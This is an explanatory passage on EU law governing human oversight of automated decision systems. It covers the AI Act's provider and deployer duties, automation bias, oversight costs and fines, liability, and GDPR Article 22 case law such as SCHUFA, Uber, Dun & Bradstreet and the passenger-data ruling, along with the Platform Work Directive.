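Laux and Ruschemeier reject this argument. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they take effectiveness as the legal standard. They argue that the requirement becomes meaningless if nobody checks whether a measure against automation bias works. They even suggest that automation bias, when it occurs, could be evidence that the provider or deployer has failed in its duty.

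Other writers also expect more than a working override button. Baum and Laux hold that overseers must be systematically prepared and able to reduce the risks substantially, so a person who approves everything without thinking does not qualify as an overseer. Fink looks at the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system and the environment they work in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), by Gaube, Langer and colleagues, measures effectiveness by how far oversight makes harm less likely or less severe. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if watching an AI agent and reacting to it is not effective enough, its provider may have to design it so that people can set limits in advance.

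The readings would lead to different results. Suppose the credit system wrongly recommends refusing 1,000 applicants and the bank's officers correct only 20 of these errors. The provider has complied if the law requires only that officers can override the system, but it has failed if the law requires oversight to succeed, even if the bank gave its officers 30 seconds per file. Under a middle reading, compliance would depend on what trained officers could achieve with this interface in realistic conditions. If they catch 600 of the errors in a trial, the bank's working conditions are the more likely problem, but if they catch only 30, the provider has probably built a system that people cannot oversee effectively.

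The middle reading fits the text best. It gives meaning to the word "effectively" without making the provider responsible for everything that happens at the bank. The rule on biometric matches also supports this reading. It requires measures to "ensure" that nobody acts on a match without two confirmations, which shows that the legislators knew how to require a particular result.

This reading still needs a threshold, which the Act does not provide. Baum and Laux note that there is no ground truth for what is "safe enough". Authorities can check documents and accuracy against fixed criteria, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily show whether oversight is effective.

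People may also disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 75%, which fails the test. But with ten applicants of each sex, these rates mean three women and four men, and an overseer might reasonably consider a difference of one person fair. The provider's threshold also does not determine whether the system is lawful, because EU discrimination law has its own requirements.

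A provider that breaches Article 14 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. But it is rarely possible to prove from a single bad decision that automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who use the provider's documentation and the system's logs to review the conditions of oversight. Article 14 does not apply yet, so the Court of Justice has not had to choose between the readings. A provider designing a system now can prepare for a strict interpretation by testing the system with people like its future overseers and keeping the results.

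## What must the organisation using the system do?

Article 26 gives the deployer, the organisation using the system, its own duties because the provider cannot prevent it from overseeing the system badly. For example, a bank could buy a credit-scoring system with a clear display and a working override, but assign oversight to a new employee who has 200 files to clear in a morning. The deployer's duties apply from the same dates as Article 14, which means December 2027 for credit scoring.

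The deployer's main duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority for the task, and to support them in it. The Act does not define these terms. For the loan officer deciding on the self-employed translator with a 14% default estimate, competence would include knowing enough about lending to judge whether good repayment records from abroad make up for a short local history. Training would cover the system's known weaknesses and ideally include some practice with wrong outputs. Authority should mean that the officer can approve the loan against the recommendation without first asking a manager whose bonus depends on speed. Support is the vaguest term, but it presumably includes enough time for each file and someone to call when the system behaves oddly.

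Firms tend to assume that an organisation chart is enough evidence of human oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the person overseeing the system has been trained or may overrule it. Training records, written authority to depart from the system's recommendations and a log of actual overrides would be better evidence.

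The overseer does not have to be an employee. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes companies that let senior staff go and then hired them back as contractors to supervise the software that had replaced them. It is unclear how common this is. Such a contractor may be highly competent but have little authority in practice if the manager who bought the system also decides whether to renew the contract.

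### A weaker duty to train staff

Article 4 contains a duty of AI literacy that covers all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk, and has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. The Commission wanted the Digital Omnibus to remove this duty and have the Commission and national governments encourage training instead. The law firm Taylor Wessing warned that literacy could become "a general aspiration", and reported that the EU's data protection bodies wanted to keep the duty.

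The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the AI literacy duty in a weaker form. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. According to the preamble, a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and was a particular burden on smaller firms.

A bank could probably satisfy the new Article 4 by giving its staff an online course, even if some of them fail it. It could not rely on that course for the people who oversee its credit scores, because Article 26 still requires them to be competent. The change to Article 4 matters more for systems outside the high-risk class, and for the period before December 2027, when Article 4 is the Act's only general rule on staff training. It also weakens the 2024 compromise on automation bias, which relied on the literacy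 duty.

### Instructions, monitoring and suspension

The deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions. For example, if the instructions require a second officer to review refusals of applicants with short credit histories, a bank must arrange that review but can decide who does it and when. To the extent that the deployer controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

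The bank must then monitor the system in use. If it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If a serious incident occurs, such as a death, the bank must immediately inform first the provider and then the others in the supply chain and the authorities.

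Suspending a system takes more authority than overriding one of its decisions. A loan officer can reject a single score, but switching off the system forces the whole department to process applications by hand, a decision that usually belongs to a senior manager. The bank therefore needs a quick way to get the officer's warning to that manager. Suppose the officer discovers that the system counts some debts twice. If the bank debates the finding for three weeks while the system keeps refusing people, the bank has probably breached Article 26, even though the officer did everything right.

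Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. This exception mentions only monitoring, so a bank would probably still have to suspend a dangerous system.

A bank monitoring for discrimination cannot compare refusals by ethnicity without data on ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The Omnibus does not oblige deployers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but it now lets them process such data to detect and correct it, if this is strictly necessary and they apply a list of safeguards.

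Deployers must keep the system's logs that they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The minimum may be too short for credit decisions, since an applicant who complains after eight months could find that the bank has deleted the record. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Public authorities may not use a system that is missing from the EU database if the Act requires it to be registered.

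Police who use a system to search recorded footage for a suspect face stricter rules. They need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. They may never take a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output.

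An organisation that buys early may avoid these duties for years, because the Omnibus postponed both the duties and the cut-off date for exempting older systems. The exemption covers deployers as well as providers. If a private bank's credit-scoring system is on the market before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change significantly afterwards, the bank would have no duty under Article 26 to train the person who oversees it.

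### Where the provider's job ends

For the credit-scoring system, the work divides roughly as follows:

| Task | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Known weaknesses | Tests for them and describes them in the instructions | Trains officers to recognise the applicants they affect |
| Overriding a score | Builds an override that changes the outcome | Lets officers use it and carries out their decisions |
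| Automation bias | Designs the interface so that officers can stay aware of it | Sets workloads and targets that leave time to disagree |
| Stopping the system | Builds a stop function with a safe state | Decides who may use it and has staff ready to take over |
| Logs | Builds automatic recording | Keeps the logs it controls |

A technical standard may make the division more precise. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German engineering association VDE, describes the planned standard EN 18229-1, which is to cover the information that providers put in their instructions, including the competence that a deployer's overseers need. A provider might then specify two years of lending experience, and the bank would have to find people who have it. But if the instructions require too little, following them may not be enough, because the deployer's duty to choose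 competent people and support them does not depend on the instructions.

A deployer can also take over the provider's side of the table. Under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces with the 2026 amendments, this happens if the deployer:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
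- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A bank that markets the score under its own brand becomes a provider, although a contract can allocate the obligations differently. A bank can also become a provider by making a substantial modification, which is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Removing the warning about short credit histories because it slows officers down could qualify. The bank would then have to show that people can still oversee the system effectively without a warning that helped them do so.

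The new provider also needs a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The original provider is no longer responsible for that system but must help the new provider. The Omnibus specifies that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also makes refusing to help punishable by a fine.

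However, the original provider owes no help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to sift CVs despite such a clause could therefore have to prove that people can oversee a system whose technical documentation it has no right to see.

### Describing oversight before the first use

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. An ordinary private employer that uses a system to rank job applicants does not have to do this assessment.

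The assessment must describe how the deployer implements the oversight measures set out in the instructions. It also covers the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how often the deployer will use the system, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. For the bank, a useful description would give the number of officers, how many files each one handles per day, and the name of the manager who can suspend the system.

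The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need its approval. A bank could accurately describe weak oversight and still use the system, though the authority would then have the evidence on file. The bank must update the assessment if its oversight arrangement changes, for example if it halves the number of officers. The Omnibus lets deployers refer to or copy relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment. This saves work but could encourage them to reuse text that does not cover oversight in detail.

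### What oversight costs

In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal, the European Commission estimated that deployers would spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on the time needed for human oversight, but it did not give the hours or wages behind this figure. The Commission's internal review panel had already found, in its *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), that the draft impact assessment did not clearly justify its cost levels or present their sources. According to DataGuidance, a supporting study put the yearly cost of all the requirements, including oversight, at about €30,000 for an average AI product.

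The cost of oversight depends mainly on how many cases people review and how long they spend on each:

yearly cost = cases reviewed × minutes per case ÷ 60 × hourly cost

Assume that an hour of an overseer's time costs the employer €40, including social contributions. The caseloads below are also assumptions.

| Arrangement | Hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Small employer reviews 300 ranked applicants, 10 minutes each | 50 | €2,000 |
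| Bank checks overall results for 3 hours a week, 50 weeks a year | 150 | €6,000 |
| Bank reviews 5,000 recommended refusals, 12 minutes each | 1,000 | €40,000 |
| Benefits agency reviews 50,000 claims, 12 minutes each | 10,000 | €400,000 |

At this rate, the Commission's estimate covers 125 to 200 hours. That is enough for a small employer, or for a bank that keeps a human on the loop to watch overall results. It is far too little for a bank that wants a person to examine every refusal, since each of the 5,000 files would get only 1.5 to 2.4 minutes. Even at €30 an hour, the reviews would cost €30,000, almost four times the top of the Commission's range. Training five officers for two days each would add €3,200 at the original rate.

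These costs don't subtract what the bank would have spent on staff without the system. If its officers used to spend 30 minutes on each of 20,000 applications, that work cost €400,000 a year. Paying €40,000 for careful review still leaves a large saving. But cutting each review from 12 minutes to two would save about €33,000 more, and Article 26 sets no minimum review time.

### Who pays when the overseer misses an error?

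Under the amended Article 99, in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a breach of Article 26 carries the same maximum fine as a provider's breach of Article 14. If the loan officer confirms a refusal that the system based on double-counted debts, and the bank is found in breach of Article 26, a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to 3% of turnover, or €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower, and the Omnibus extends this to somewhat larger companies called small mid-caps. A small lender with a turnover of €20 million would face a fine of at most €600,000. Each country decides how far it can fine its own public authorities, so a benefits office might face no fine.

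The fine is for breaching a duty, and a missed error is not in itself a breach. If the bank trained the officer well and allowed enough time, it can argue that it complied. A bank that assigns an untrained person breaches Article 26 even if the system never makes a mistake. The bank is the deployer, so the officer does not risk a fine under this provision. A self-employed financial adviser who uses such a system could be both deployer and overseer, and would then risk the fine personally.

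The original list of breaches that carry this maximum, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, omits breaches of Articles 4 and 27. The Omnibus added only the duties to cooperate under Article 25. National law therefore sets the penalties for neglecting AI literacy or the impact assessment. The main exception is systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, including many whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For these systems, the office can fine breaches of any applicable provision, but it can act against a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group.

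A fine does not compensate the applicant, but the revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 will help some victims. Member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault for defective products, now expressly including software. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes, it also creates duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

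The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a patient hurt by a surgical robot could rely on it, but the translator who lost a loan could not. A hospital overseer's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective robot owes the patient, though the manufacturer might recover part of the money from the hospital.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) left liability out of the AI Act because "distinct future rules" would deal with it. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which could have covered deployers. The directive would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused an AI system to do harm, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 without a replacement.

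That law might not have helped the translator much either. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanwashing* that critics faulted the proposal for protecting trade secrets at the expense of claimants and for excluding systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies an incentive to say a system had a human in the loop without explaining what the human did. The translator now has to rely on national contract or tort law, or on discrimination or data protection law. Proof that the bank neglected Article 26 could help show fault, but its weight will probably vary between countries.

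### Penalties in contracts

Companies can also settle responsibility among themselves. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (September 2026) formally models the penalties a provider might promise to pay if its human backup fails. It assumes that clients cannot tell from a good output whether the provider has a capable person as backup. A large enough penalty could show that it does, because the promise would be too expensive for a provider without one. The model concerns what courts will enforce between businesses, and does not predict how fines or discipline affect an overseer's behaviour.

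In the model, the penalty must compensate the client on average without exceeding what the provider can pay or what a court will enforce. If a failure costs the client €100,000 but the client can prove only half of all failures, the penalty has to be €200,000. If the person checking the output uses the same underlying AI model as the system, both may make the same mistake, which makes failures harder to prove. If the client can prove only 40% of failures, the penalty rises to €250,000. A court that awards no more than the actual loss would cut either penalty to €100,000, which is too little to compensate the client on average.

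The model assumes that courts will enforce penalties above the actual loss only if they recognise reliable human backup as a legitimate interest. It also assumes that this interest exists only where penalties already let clients distinguish good providers from bad ones, so expectations about enforcement can sustain themselves. In the calibration for England, the market drifts towards plain compensation if participants expect courts to enforce less than 1.77 times the actual loss, and settles at a higher level if they expect more. A long withdrawal of insurance can push expectations below that threshold, and restoring the insurance does not bring them back up.

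A computer has checked the central proofs, so the open question is whether the assumptions hold. The author, who runs a compliance firm, calibrated the numbers from legal sources rather than market data, and knows of no court that has recognised the interest. The practical stakes may also be modest, because companies can write the backup into the contract as a separate obligation, such as a promise to keep four trained reviewers on duty. In the model, the loss from the legal trap is at most the cost of drafting such clauses.

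### The overseer as an employee

National employment law, not the AI Act, determines whether a bank can recover its losses from the loan officer, and it often protects employees from the full cost of ordinary mistakes. German courts, for example, generally make an employee pay nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence and usually the full amount for gross negligence, with some allowance for hardship. An officer who confirms hundreds of refusals without opening the files might be found grossly negligent, unless the bank's targets left no time to open them.

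Employers can also discipline or dismiss the people who oversee a system. McClune argues that existing systems penalise the person who overrides them. The Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but an officer disciplined only for overriding too many scores has not reported a breach. Article 26 offers an indirect argument for protection, since someone who risks dismissal for using a power arguably lacks the authority the article requires. The EU's platform work law more directly protects staff who override decisions.

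The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. The operators believed the valve was closed and made the situation worse by acting on that belief. Elish accepts that operators can make mistakes, but argues that people hold them responsible for outcomes over which they had only limited control.

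Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green, a researcher who studied oversight of government algorithms and makes a related argument that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. The two arguments complement each other, because an agency that can blame a caseworker has less reason to fix or abandon the software.

Article 26 answers part of this criticism by requiring the deployer to choose, train, empower and support the overseer. The deployer pays the fine if it does not. An investigator who finds that a loan officer missed an obvious error would therefore also have to ask how many files the officer had that day and whether anyone had explained the system's weaknesses. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that automation bias could itself be evidence that the provider or deployer failed, which would strengthen this answer.

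The duty can also work against the overseer. A bank that keeps training certificates and a written power to override the system has good evidence that it complied, but the same documents make the officer look more responsible for the mistake. Whether the blame is fair depends on things the certificates do not record, such as the pace of work and how the bank treated the last person who disagreed with the system. The provider's logs and the bank's staffing records could show some of this, but the officer may need a court or a market surveillance authority to obtain them.

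## When must a person make or review the decision?

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act place duties on companies and public bodies, but a rejected loan applicant cannot use them to demand a human decision. The Act gives people affected by an Annex III system at most a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. Rights to a human decision or review come from other EU laws, most of which already apply. The broadest is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

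### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing of their data and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The legal overview *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* links this right to human dignity because it protects people from becoming mere objects of a machine's decision. The right is not limited to listed high-risk uses or particular technologies. It applies equally to a bank that refuses everyone under 21 with a one-line spreadsheet formula and to one that uses a neural network.

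The effect on the person has to be serious. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement. Software that stops someone's housing benefit would also qualify, but a film recommender would not.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) reviews the debate. If it were only a right, a bank could refuse applicants automatically until one of them objected, whereas under a prohibition the bank needs a legal exception first. The Court of Justice read it as a prohibition in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case described below.

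There are three exceptions, which GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR* page reproduces. A solely automated decision is allowed if:

- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Suppose a bank's system automatically refuses the self-employed translator with a 14% default estimate, and the bank relies on the contract exception. The translator can ask for a person to reconsider, and can send repayment records from abroad. The bank normally has one month to respond.

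A law that authorises automated decisions can use other safeguards. Germany's tax code, for example, lets tax offices issue fully automated assessments, but the tax return must include a field for anything the taxpayer thinks an official should look at. Filling in that field takes the return out of the automatic process. This takes much less effort than an appeal, but it only helps people who know what the field does.

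The contract exception depends on what "necessary" means. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, read it narrowly in guidelines it revised in February 2018. Full automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. The group accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might have no practical alternative to sifting them automatically, an argument that would be hard to make with 80 applications.

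A breach of Article 22 of the GDPR can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for breaching the AI Act's oversight rules is lower. The GDPR also lets people claim compensation for damage a breach causes them, so the translator may have a claim that the Product Liability Directive does not offer.

### When a person's involvement counts

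An organisation can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision. The applicant then loses the right to demand human intervention, since a human has supposedly intervened already. This gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who does very little.

Under the Working Party's guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

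This test depends on what the reviewer does, so a job description proves little. Suppose a loan officer sees only the translator's name, the 14% estimate and a button marked "confirm". The officer may have the authority to refuse, but has no information that could justify refusing. If the officer can open the whole file and ask for more documents, pressing the button could record a real human decision.

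In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide that equates "solely" automated decisions with decisions made without meaningful human intervention. It announced the final guidance in July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), using loan and job applications as examples. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, human intervention should make decisions more careful and prevent unintentional exclusion or discrimination.

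Public bodies often use software to choose whom to investigate, for example which benefit claims to check for fraud. In October 2024, the Dutch authority advised that such automated risk selection is lawful without a specific law if the body has examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand, reassesses it periodically, and has people meaningfully assess the selected cases (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). The human assessment protects a claimant from losing a benefit because of a risk score alone. It doesn't change who is selected, so a group that the software picks out too often will still face more investigations than others.

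The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, published *TechDispatch #2/2025* (September 2025) on human oversight of automated decisions. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), effective oversight requires that operators have a way to override decisions, all the information necessary to evaluate them, and a clear interface. Operators should also be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions".

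In a May checklist, the EDPS (2026) adds that oversight should be proportionate to risk. Processing likely to put people's rights at high risk needs more formal, robust and fail-safe procedures, while a lighter approach may be enough elsewhere. In every case, the organisation should define and document the oversight and support it with training. The lighter approach probably has little relevance to Article 22 decisions, which have serious effects by definition. Neither regulator's advice binds a court, but a company that ignores it will find it harder to defend its reviewers' work.

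### The Uber drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers, three in the United Kingdom and one in Portugal, after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers argued that an algorithm had dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialised risk team investigated such cases and that two employees had to agree before the company deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

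The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge those employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before their accounts were deactivated. The court ordered Uber to explain how it had reached the decisions. In October 2023, another Amsterdam judge found that Uber had not fully complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

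Having more than one reviewer did not help Uber's case. A second person who looks only at the fraud flag adds little if the first did the same, because neither has an independent reason to disagree with it. Talking to the driver could have provided one. For example, a driver who seemed to be lengthening the route on purpose might have been avoiding a closed bridge.

The ruling also required Uber to provide evidence of its human review. A driver cannot know how long an employee in another country spent on the file. To provide this evidence, the company has to record what its reviewers looked at and why they agreed with the software. The ruling binds only the parties, and courts in other countries may demand less.

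### When a score is already the decision

The first major ruling of the Court of Justice on Article 22 concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells this score to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it was calculated, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret.

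SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

On 7 December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. Its main reason was that there would otherwise be a gap in protection. OQ could not have got an explanation from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, or from SCHUFA, which would not have had to give one because the bank made the final decision.

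An earlier score can therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act similarly classify a ranking tool as high-risk even though a recruiter uses it. But the Court's test depends on how the lender acts in practice, while the classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

A credit agency now needs one of the three exceptions if its clients rely strongly on its scores. It usually has neither a contract with the applicant nor the applicant's explicit consent, so it would need a law that authorises the scoring. The German court that referred the case seriously doubted whether the German provision on scoring was compatible with the GDPR, and the Court of Justice left that question to the German court.

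Lenders could also rely on the score less, but the Court did not set a threshold for "strongly". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a poor score is fairly clearly relying on it strongly. The case is harder if the bank refuses 70 of them after also looking at their income, savings and existing debts. The refusal rate alone doesn't settle the question, since a careful loan officer might agree with an accurate score most of the time. The bank would need to show that its officers had reached their own view.

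### The right to know what to contest

A right to human review is of little use to someone who does not know what went wrong. The Court addressed this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she could not afford it. Austrian authorities and courts decided that she was entitled to meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet gave her too little, so she asked a court in Vienna to enforce the decision.

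On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people in this position have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. It could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

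Once the translator learns that their short local credit history raised the estimate, they know to send the reviewer foreign repayment records instead of arguing about income. The Court saw the explanation as a way for people to express their point of view and contest the decision.

A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which balances the interests in each case. National law cannot decide in advance that trade secrets always take priority. Under the ruling, the applicant still depends on the authority or court to check the confidential material, but the company cannot decide the dispute itself.

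The customer had a right to this information because the assessment was an automated decision under Article 22. If a person had played a meaningful part in the decision, the GDPR would not clearly have entitled her to the same explanation. This gives companies another reason to overstate their reviewers' involvement.

### Reviewing matches in passenger data

The most detailed requirements for human reviewers come from a court case about the Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016. Under the directive, airlines send booking data, such as names, itineraries and payment details, to a national passenger information unit. The unit compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. A person must review every match individually, and no authority may base a decision that seriously harms someone on the automated result alone.

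The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the national law that implemented the directive. The Belgian Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether such extensive surveillance was compatible with fundamental rights. On 21 June 2022, the Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly (C-817/19).

Errors were a central concern for the Court. It cited Commission figures for 2018 and 2019 in which human reviewers found that at least five of every six people matched by the software were false positives. At that rate, if the software flagged 600 passengers, a reviewer who confirmed every match would wrongly send at least 500 of them on to the police.

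The Court therefore required governments to write clear and precise rules for the review. Staff need objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated process discriminated. They must document the review so that others can check whether it was lawful. If the reviewer's result differs from the software's, the authorities should, where appropriate, prefer the reviewer's.

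The Court also held that the directive excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention, because it requires criteria that people have set in advance. The Court was worried that nobody might be able to understand why such a system had flagged a passenger. The reviewer could then not check the match properly, and the passenger could not effectively challenge it in court.

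Every member state has to apply the directive as the Court of Justice interpreted it. In Belgium, the Constitutional Court annulled parts of the national law in October 2023. The Court of Justice was interpreting the words "pre-determined criteria" in one directive, so its judgment does not ban machine learning in policing generally. Its argument about reviewers is easier to apply elsewhere. If the law relies on people to correct a system that is often wrong, those people need criteria for disagreeing with it.

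### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, goes further than the GDPR for people who find work through apps. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of these people in the EU at about 43 million. The directive's rules on automated systems cover the self-employed as well as employees. They also apply to decisions that software only supports, so a platform cannot avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer.

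Suppose a delivery app's software flags a courier for fraud because her GPS track shows long detours. Under the GDPR, the platform might suspend her account automatically and argue that this was necessary for the contract. Article 10 of the directive rules this out by requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account or contract, or any other decision equally harmful to the worker.

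If a platform suspends someone who works through it, it must give them written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. They can discuss the facts with a contact person who has the necessary competence, training and authority. They can also request a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated their rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, compensate them.

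An app could leave the courier's account open but offer her half as many deliveries, which would cut her income as much as a two-week suspension each month. She could argue that this is a decision of equivalent detriment, so a person should have taken it. That would be difficult to argue if her income fell through thousands of small allocation decisions, none of which was harmful in itself.

The directive's general oversight duties are better suited to this problem. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate, with workers' representatives involved, how decisions made or supported by their automated systems affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment. An evaluation could show that couriers who refuse night shifts later get fewer daytime offers. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination or a violation of workers' rights, the platform must take the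 necessary steps, which may include changing the system or stopping its use.

The platform must have enough staff for this oversight, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Unlike the AI Act, the directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this job. For example, a manager could not lawfully punish an employee for reinstating too many couriers whom the software had flagged for suspension.

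Even this directive does not set a minimum time for each decision, so a platform could give one employee 300 proposed suspensions a day and claim that a human decided all of them. The Amsterdam ruling suggests how a court might respond, but it concerned the GDPR. The duty to give reasons would also help workers, because an employee who must explain a suspension in writing has to find out at least something about it.

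Most workers cannot use these rights yet. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, but only four of the 27 did so on time (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, EUobserver, 2026). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which the Hungarian outlet 444 lists with the other three in the keywords of Haász's report on the missed deadline (2026).

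About half of the remaining countries were debating legislation at the start of December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, while France was still drafting its law. A month before the deadline, Bronowicka and Kocher wrote in *Employees without Employers* (2026) that Germany's upper house had recently called on the government to present a draft bill. The Brussels Times (2026) reports in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* that the Commission has urged governments to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can also take late countries to the Court of Justice and ask for financial penalties.

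A courier in Berlin generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might be able to claim damages from the state for its delay. Meanwhile, Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to her, but it has exceptions and is narrower because it focuses on solely automated decisions.

### Complaints about online content

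Social networks, marketplaces and other online platforms make far more automated decisions than banks or delivery apps, and the Digital Services Act does not require a person to make each one. A video platform's software may delete a video or suspend an account by itself. Users then have at least six months to complain free of charge under Article 20. The platform must decide on the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

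The rule has applied to the largest online platforms since 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Small companies are generally exempt. The rule also covers people who reported content and disagree with the platform's decision to leave it up. For example, a person who posted a video and a person who considers it defamatory can both have their complaints handled with human involvement.

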